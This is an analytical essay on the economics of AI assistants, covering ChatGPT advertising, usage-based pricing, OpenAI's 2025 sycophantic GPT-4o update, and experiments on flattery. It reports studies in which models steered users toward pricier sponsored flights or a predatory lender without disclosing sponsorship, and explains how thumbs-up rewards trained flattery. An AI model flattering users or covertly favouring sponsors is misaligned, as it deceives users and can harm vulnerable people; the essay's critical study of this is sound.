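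Free users bring in money through ads. AdExchanger reported that early ChatGPT advertisers paid $60 per thousand views, about nine times Facebook's 2022 price. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses for the marketing company Evertune and found ads in about 13% of them. At those rates, the average response earns about 0.8 cents.

An estimate based on OpenAI's ad revenue is much lower. Its ad business was running at $2 billion a year in late 2026, which is about $2 per weekly user, or 0.1 cents per reply. This average includes subscribers and people in countries without ads, so the figure for a free user who sees ads is probably between the two estimates.

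Ad revenue depends more on what users ask about than on how many questions they ask. Robinson found ads in only 6.7% of responses about games. In Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, shopping prompts, with phrases such as "where to buy", produced ads 72% of the time. If each ad view earns the same amount, a reply to a shopper earns between 0.6 and 4.3 cents.

| Customer | Revenue from one more reply | Assumed computing cost | Gain or loss |
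|---|---|---|---|
| Free user, average question | 0.1 to 0.8 cents | 0.3 cents | −0.2 to +0.5 cents |
| Free user, shopping question | 0.6 to 4.3 cents | 0.3 cents | +0.3 to +4.0 cents |
| Subscriber at $20 a month | 0 | 1 cent | −1 cent |
| Business paying by volume | 1.5 cents (assumed) | 1 cent | +0.5 cents |

At the price in the last row, the company keeps a third of what it charges, in line with Sacra's figure of 33% for OpenAI's gross margin.

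At 1 cent a reply, a $20 subscription covers 2,000 replies a month, or about 67 a day. Someone who gets ten a day costs the company $3 a month, leaving $17 for everything else, while someone who gets 100 a day costs $30, a $10 loss. Netflix was in the same position when it rented DVDs by mail, and AI companies have responded similarly. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that AI use is still partly subsidized and that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, recently added usage limits that frustrated many customers.

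Extra use can still be profitable if it stops people from canceling. Suppose the subscriber who gets ten replies a day has a 5% chance of canceling each month, and one more reply a day would cut this to 4.9%. They would stay about 12 days longer on average, which would earn the company $6.90 after the cost of their usual replies. The extra replies would cost $6.10 over the life of the subscription, leaving a gain of 80 cents. If computing cost half as much, the gain would be about $4.50. Cheaper computing therefore strengthens the motive to increase subscribers' use, much as streaming did for Netflix.

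A business that pays by volume is different because its bill rises with every reply. Enterprise customers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate of over $1 million a year. In the same article, an analyst named Rolfes says Claude has shifted toward payment by use and expects subscriptions to disappear. Charging by use gives an AI company a reason to favor replies that are longer than necessary, or software agents that take unnecessary steps. But the business sees the bill and can switch suppliers, so it is better protected than a teenager on social media. That protection is imperfect, since Forrester says companies already struggle to work out their total AI costs.

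### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI had delayed its advertising plans in December 2025. On January 16, 2026, it announced that ads would appear below ChatGPT's answers for American users of the free version and of Go, a plan that costs $8 a month (Fortune, 2026). The test began on February 9 with logged-in adults. Someone who asked for recipe ideas might see an ad for a grocery delivery service, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. That offer makes sense for OpenAI because it pays for every reply, while Facebook would have little reason to limit scrolling.

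OpenAI then expanded its advertising quickly. From May, advertisers could buy ads through a self-service system. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reports that OpenAI also began showing ads to logged-out users because some advertisers wanted to spend more than it could accommodate. By August 31, the ads were available in over 40 countries. The more expensive plans, starting with Plus at $20 a month, had no ads when the ads launched. OpenAI said it would always offer a plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that it did not rule out adding them to other paid plans.

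Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that ChatGPT's ad system uses a custom language model to work out what the user is trying to do over several turns of the conversation, and that advertisers then compete in an auction. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system can also draw on their wider ChatGPT history. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or outcomes such as purchases.

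This makes ChatGPT's ads more like those in Google search than those in a social media feed. A single question about mattresses may earn more than an hour of conversation about a novel. In Adthena's *ChatGPT ads trial*, a marketing company ran over 1,500 prompts and found that words such as "best" and "buy" triggered ads, mostly on the first prompt, while emotional language made little difference. If that still holds, OpenAI gains more from getting people to ask ChatGPT their shopping questions than from keeping them talking afterwards.

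But longer use has some advertising value of its own. Someone who has spent months telling ChatGPT about their budget, children and bad back is easier to target with a mattress ad. The more users confide in ChatGPT, the more OpenAI can earn when they eventually want to buy something.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that annualized ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That pace may not last beyond the shopping season. The Daily Upside reports that in April OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. OpenAI will almost certainly miss that target, because its ad revenue reached a pace of $1 billion a year only at the end of August. Even at $3 billion a year from September on, the year's total would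 be around $1.5 billion. OpenAI projects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so advertising is still a small part of the business.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI promises to label ads clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also says advertisers cannot see private conversations.

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa tested part of this in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an August 2026 audit. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial backgrounds, then ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, and that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. That is fewer than three ads per 100 conversations, far below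 Robinson's figure of 13% of responses. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the prompts.

Accounts with lower incomes saw more ads. Each additional $1,000 in median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference in income would cut the odds by almost two-thirds. The audit could not show why. Advertisers might have chosen those audiences, or the simulated conversations might have differed by income.

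An audit of this kind can confirm that an ad is labeled, but checking whether the answer above it is neutral is much harder. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted ChatGPT's answers to favor a product, because they have no access to its training data or methods. Nothing in the audit suggests that OpenAI has done this. But the company says it wants to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

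### Companies that refuse ads, for now

Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude. PPC Land reports that the company based the decision on Claude's constitution, the document that guides the model's training, and spent millions on a Super Bowl commercial attacking OpenAI's advertising plans. Rosenquist and colleagues predicted this kind of competition, in which a company wins customers by advertising that its product is better for them.

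Refusing ads also costs Anthropic little. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Even if Anthropic could match ChatGPT's post-Cyber Monday ad sales, its revenue would rise by less than 5%. A company with hundreds of millions of free users and few business customers would find it much harder to keep a promise not to run ads. Refusing ads also does not remove the incentive to sell more computing to businesses.

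Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, but in the spring Search Engine Land reported that the company had not ruled them out. Google already sells ads in AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google introduced these ads on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to 11 more countries by the end of that year.

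An assistant can help advertisers without showing ads itself. Meta, for example, uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps, as Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) point out in *Monetizing Intelligence*. More messages to Meta's assistant can therefore make a person's later time on Instagram more valuable, much as WhatsApp's data could help Facebook's advertising business.

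### When an ad costs more than it earns

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company deciding whether to include an ad in each answer to a free user. An ad brings in money immediately if the user reads the answer. An answer without an ad earns nothing at first, but it adds to the user's good experience with the assistant. As that experience accumulates, users become more likely to return, and they subscribe once it reaches a certain level. Ads make users more likely to leave for good, but they also make those who stay readier to subscribe.

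The company does best by showing an ad only when

expected ad revenue now > *β* × (future value after an ad-free answer − future value after an answer with an ad)

where *β* is less than 1 because money is worth less to the company later.

Suppose a subscriber is worth $300 in discounted future profit and an ad brings in 6 cents, the launch price. If leaving the ad out raises the chance that this user eventually subscribes by one in 10,000, the ad-free answer is worth 3 cents, and the company should show the ad. If it raises the chance by three in 10,000, the ad-free answer is worth 9 cents, and the company should leave the ad out. If an advertiser would pay 20 cents to appear beside the question, the company should show the ad in both cases.

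Rivals move the cutoff toward fewer ads because annoyed users can go elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, companies that show many ads earn more at first but lose users and are slower to gain subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later does not fully repair the damage. Calvano and colleagues similarly find that Instagram might cut its ads when rivals become more addictive. But Zhang and colleagues treat the rival as a fixed alternative, so their model does not show what happens when several companies adjust their ads in response to each other.

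In the model, the company also has a reason to increase use that does not depend on ads, because each ad-free answer a free user reads brings them closer to subscribing. In the basic version, that reason disappears once they subscribe, since subscribers pay the same fee every month and never leave. In practice, some subscribers cancel, so the company still has some reason to increase their use, as in the cancellation example above.

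### Ads that pay for better service

Ji and colleagues explain how advertising can also benefit people who would never pay. They consider a single company that offers several plans, which differ in price, amount of advertising and quality. Higher quality can mean a better model or more messages. Each user has a value *θ*, from 0 to 1, for how much they value quality. The company cannot see anyone's *θ*, so it has to design plans that people will choose for themselves.

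This makes a cheap plan costly in an indirect way. If it is too good, people who would have paid for the premium plan will switch to it, unless the company lowers the premium price. Ji and colleagues measure what a user is worth after this effect with the formula

*v*(*θ*) = *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*))/*f*(*θ*)

where *F*(*θ*) is the share of users below *θ* and *f*(*θ*) is how common users are at that level. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this becomes 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for everyone below 0.5. A company that earns only from subscriptions would offer those people nothing useful, even though they value the service.

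Better service can also raise ad revenue, since a more capable assistant can match ads to people's needs more accurately. Suppose each unit of quality brings in an extra 0.2 from advertisers. If we ignore how much the ads themselves reduce quality, the company would now serve everyone above 0.4, so a tenth of all users would gain access.

This makes other users worse off. When some plans have a few ads and others have none, mid-tier plans are worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. This gives premium users a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users overall than a ban or no limit, because it protects quality while preserving some of the revenue that funds it.

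These results assume a monopoly, and a rival's ad-free plan would make it harder to raise the premium price. Ji and colleagues also assume that better answers make ads more valuable, because Google and Microsoft describe using conversations to target ads. Still, the model shows a real drawback of banning ads, which critics of advertising often overlook. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes surveys in which free users of ChatGPT preferred a version with ads, while subscribers preferred to keep paying.

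### Whether models favor sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a company asks a model to help with sales. They set up 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company that earns commission from some airlines, and encouraged the models to favor those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and another that cost a little over half as much.

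In 18 of the 23 models, the expensive sponsored flight won more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
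|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often of these four, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Across all the models, nondisclosure averaged 65%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a check for factual errors would have missed the lack of disclosure.

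The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to people who seemed well off (64% of the time on average) than to people who seemed poor (49%). Telling the model to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases, but it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend sponsored flights more often, frequently over 90% of the time. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it in 71% of trials.

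These tests show what could happen if a company let ads affect its assistant's answers, or if a travel or shopping site built its own assistant on one of these models. They do not describe ChatGPT's current ads, which OpenAI says have no effect on answers, and AI companies have since released newer models. *Just Ask for a Table*, a follow-up to the study, found that a short request for a table was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in 12 models, but users who do not suspect a bias have no reason to try this.

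### Steering a purchase and prolonging a conversation

Biased recommendations and pressure to keep talking are separate harms, and an assistant can cause either one alone. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, the company earns its commission when the user buys a ticket, and the conversation can end there. In another test, a student asked for help with a math problem, and the model could promote a paid study service. All the models tried to solve the problem, but Gemini 3 Pro also recommended the service 31% of the time. A student who followed that advice would leave the assistant for another company's website.

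Advertising that pays by the click or the sale mainly creates a risk of bias. This case resembles the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which misleading ads harm users even though the platform cannot make users stay longer. Pressure to prolong use comes from other sources of profit, such as payment by volume of use, a fee that people keep paying out of habit, or ads that appear at regular intervals however the conversation goes. An app that sold unlimited chats with an artificial companion for a monthly fee could have a motive to prolong use even without advertisers.

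The remedies also differ. Keeping ads out of answers protects someone choosing a flight, but it doesn't help someone who has been talking to an assistant until 3 a.m.

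## How training on user feedback produced sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when an AI assistant agrees with, flatters or validates the user more than accuracy or the user's interest supports. ChatGPT had rivals and usage metrics at the time but no ads, so the episode helps separate the three explanations.

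### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developer then turns it into an assistant, usually in the two stages that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. In the first stage, the model trains on good answers that people or other models have written. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

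Many of these scores come from human judgments. People can't judge every answer that a model writes during training, so the company collects a limited number of judgments and trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. In the most common version, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and its training adjusts the scores until this formula matches how often raters prefer answer A to answer B:

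chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user's opinion and raters choose it 55% of the time. To match that rate, the reward model has to score the agreeing answer 0.2 points higher. An assistant that copied the raters would agree 55% of the time, but reinforcement learning on its own would push the assistant toward always agreeing, because the agreeing answer always scores higher.

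Companies usually hold the assistant back with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. If the penalty has strength *β*, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of agreeing by *e*^(0.2/*β*). For an assistant that originally agreed half the time, the results are:

| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | How often the assistant agrees after training |
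|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

Raters may prefer answers that agree with them without noticing it, and training on that preference can produce an assistant that almost never disagrees with users. This can happen even if raters don't enjoy flattery, because when they don't know the right answer, one that matches what they already believe will tend to look more accurate.

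*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found this pattern. All five assistants it tested were sycophantic, and in the preference data it analyzed, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Those assistants are now obsolete, but the finding shows that AI companies knew about the problem well before April 2025. After the episode, experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that fixing it fully would require substantial changes to training.

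### A new reward for thumbs-ups

In practice, a company combines several scores when training a model. OpenAI scores answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The company chooses the weight of each score, as a social media company does for likes and comments. But a feed's weights select from posts that already exist, while these weights change what the model writes.

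ChatGPT users can give any answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The April update to GPT-4o, the model most people got by default, added a reward based on those ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company concluded that this change and others had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

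Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower than a plain one on the main signal but 0.4 points higher on the thumbs signal. Suppose also that the penalty *β* is 0.1 and the assistant originally flatters half the time.

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on thumbs | Flattering answer's overall advantage | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.05 | 38% |
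| 80% | 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | +0.05 | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | +0.15 | 82% |

In the example, moving a fifth of the weight from one signal to the other turns a model that flatters less than before into one that flatters more, even though nobody has decided that the assistant should flatter people.

OpenAI's diagnosis was tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), attributes the sycophancy more simply to OpenAI putting too much weight on conversations that users liked.

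A thumbs-up also records only what someone thinks at that moment. A user might like an answer that praises their plan to quit a job, then learn months later that the plan was bad. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI did not always pay much attention to how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues, who were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, objected and asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

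For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI used return rates to choose between finished versions of the model, and neither of its accounts describes them as a reward in training. Choosing between versions is a weaker form of selection than training, but both favored answers that people liked immediately. The A/B tests also counted thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, one of the signals the company had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well on a test that counts them, so the tests were a poor check on whether the new reward had gone wrong.

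Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried each new version and judged how it felt, which staff called a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described the objection more mildly. It said that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. It also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a formal test result.

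OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The people deciding on the launch therefore had to weigh favorable numbers against a few people's impressions. OpenAI said it went ahead because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was the wrong call.

### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that HH was calling them geniuses. When one person jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

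The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. On X that Sunday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for making the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. The version OpenAI restored, GG, was one of those updates, from late March. OpenAI kept it to preserve its improvements in math, science and coding.

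Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the harmful conversations reported that spring and summer. The cases don't establish that sycophancy caused each crisis, but they show that users could come to serious harm while the company's usage figures looked good.

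OpenAI could not have detected such harm from those figures. After August, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 people on each version, that would be about 70 people per group. If a new version doubled the number to 140, a company counting such cases could detect the difference, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The extra 70 cases would barely change the average return rate, and would raise it slightly if those people came back more often.

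There was also earlier evidence that heavy use could be a warning sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people use it more, but the result was still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof that the product was helping.

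### Changes to testing, and a backlash

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat bad behavior, including personality problems, as a reason to block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates.

These changes address how HH got through. They give someone who thinks a model feels wrong more power to stop it, and they add a measure that can fall while thumbs-ups rise. But the promise to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" may not prevent sycophancy, because a person who has enjoyed months of flattery may be very satisfied. YouTube's satisfaction surveys have the same weakness.

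In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users hated the change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that some described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold" and "soulless", and that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

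*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. In the week after GPT-5's release, 27% of posts complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints involved emotional attachment or support, whereas an earlier study cited in the paper classified only about 2% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or emotional matters. Reddit posters are not typical users, and angry people post more, but a small part of ChatGPT's use clearly produced a large part of the pressure to bring the old model back.

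The forum also shows that attachment to ChatGPT began long before HH. Posts about companionship and therapy started to increase almost immediately after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, nearly a year before the April update. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and OpenAI added memory and a more humanlike voice around the same time. The thumbs signal may explain why HH was so extreme, but not why people had already become attached to GPT-4o.

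### A flattering model without ads

OpenAI showed no ads in April 2025, so if flattery led a user to send more messages, the company had to pay to answer them and earned no advertising revenue in return. It still chose a version of its product that brought people back more often, as Netflix did when it adopted autoplay without advertising.

Expected advertising revenue is harder to rule out, as it was with Instagram before it had ads. But neither OpenAI's two accounts nor the Times investigation mentions such a motive, and subscriptions already gave the company a strong reason to want more users. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025. That is about $12.50 for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, whereas ads were bringing in only around $2 a year per weekly user in late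 2026. The $12.50 figure overstates the value of an additional user, because new users are less likely to subscribe than existing ones, but subscriptions were still reason enough for OpenAI to care whether people came back each day.

OpenAI's own description of its goals fits a subscription business. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful, and that it expected people to subscribe if ChatGPT helped them.

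Return rate does differ from time spent, since an assistant that solves a problem in two minutes does badly on time spent but may do well on return rate. But HH did well on return rate too. Return rate is a better metric than time spent when people use an assistant to fix a spreadsheet, but not much better when someone comes back every evening to hear that they are right.

The metrics explanation fits the launch best. OpenAI measured what users liked and how often they returned, but it had no measure of sycophancy. Staff raised an objection that the company could have acted on, but managers chose to trust the metrics over the people whose job was to notice this kind of problem. The choice of metric also reflected OpenAI's commercial aims, since Turley joined to develop products that would make money. Many of the people the company hired as it grew came from large technology companies that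 already worked this way.

### What competition added

There is little evidence that a particular rival caused the April launch. OpenAI was competing with Google and others, but it doesn't mention them in its two accounts, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone rushed HH out in response to a competitor.

The evidence is stronger for the months after GPT-5. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, linked to a list of goals, including raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could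 soon choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

In this case, competition pushed OpenAI back toward a warmer product only a few months after it had made ChatGPT less validating. A warm assistant need not be sycophantic, since it can still tell someone that their business plan is bad. But a team that has to raise daily users by 5% in under three months has a reason not to check too closely whether it is making the assistant warm or sycophantic.

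On December 1, Altman went further and declared a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users. OpenAI had used the label before, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), but this time it delayed its advertising plans to focus on ChatGPT. Altman's priorities included making ChatGPT more personalized, faster, more reliable and able to answer a wider range of questions, and Turley said the team wanted it to feel "more intuitive and personal" (Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*).

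Most of these changes are good for users, as is delaying ads. Two other parts of the memo are more worrying. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. Raters make the same comparison when producing data for a reward model, so a slight preference for agreement could improve a model's ranking as well as its training score. A company could therefore make its model more sycophantic simply by trying to beat its rivals on a respected test.

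Tangermann interprets the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. The quoted words don't show that, because OpenAI could also use feedback to learn which answers people later regretted, and by then it had tests for sycophancy.

The delay also doesn't prove that advertising didn't matter. OpenAI had already been testing several kinds of ads, and Briefly's *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* notes that ads could push users to other chatbots. A company that expects to earn money from ads for many years has good reason to put them off while it risks losing its audience. Meta did something similar when it accepted fewer ads on Reels. OpenAI announced its first ads only about six weeks after the memo. The memo shows that OpenAI put keeping users ahead of early ad revenue, whether it wanted those users for subscriptions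 or for ads.

### Missed goals and a new metric

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when HH launched. OpenAI missed its target of one billion by the end of 2025 and was struggling with subscriber cancellations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It passed a billion by the start of August 2026 (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026)). This growth was very fast, but a company can feel under pressure even while it doubles in size if its target is higher.

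On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users and to aim for "time-discounted revenue", which counts money more the sooner it arrives. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman also wanted projects to target results in six months instead of two years. OpenAI's annualized revenue was then about 20% below its internal target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

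The new metric gives OpenAI less reason to value return visits that never lead to a payment, which might have weakened the case for a version like HH. But it counts a subscriber who stays because ChatGPT always agrees with them the same as one who stays because it is useful. If flattery attracts subscribers quickly but they are slow to lose trust in ChatGPT, a metric with a six-month horizon would favor it.

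## Whether users reward flattery and companies supply it

Competition will push AI companies toward sycophancy only if sycophancy wins them users. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o suggested that it does, because people returned more often to the version that flattered them. But the tests did not separate the effect of flattery from that of the update's other changes. Two large experiments in 2026 varied sycophancy deliberately, and their results seem to conflict on whether people want it.

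### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

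Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested what this does to people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict like those on Reddit and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do.

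After the live conversation, people with the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they would be about 13% more likely to come back with a similar question. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes the harm "also drives engagement". But the experiments measured only what people said they would do after a single exposure, and nobody had the chance to return.

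### Decision tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, sharing $3 with a stranger or working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision, alone in about a third of the tasks and after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes in the others.

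One kind of chatbot imitated ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction raised the share to 77%.

Participants did not reward the extra support. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, on five-point scales. After each conversation, they chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one later. Overall, 65% chose the same one, and extra sycophancy lowered that figure by 1.5 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out all but a very small increase. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the figure by more than five points, so the model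 affected their choice much more than the sycophancy did.

The ordinary chatbot also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct one. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that sycophantic advice would push such people further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the two groups' choices were about as far apart as when people decided alone. This chatbot also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so participants may have liked it less because it was less helpful, not because they disliked flattery.

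### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every important respect:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conflicts with other people | Mostly decisions about money, risk and sharing |
| Comparison | Affirming chatbot against a disapproving one | Extra-sycophantic chatbot against an ordinary one |
| Exposure | One reply or one conversation | Six or seven conversations in about an hour |
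| Measure of demand | Stated likelihood of returning | Choice of the same or a different chatbot, with a small chance of counting |
| Effect of sycophancy on demand | About 13% higher | 1.5 percentage points lower |

Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that says they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people do not want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give them. Both findings can be true, and most of the disagreement probably arises because the studies made different comparisons.

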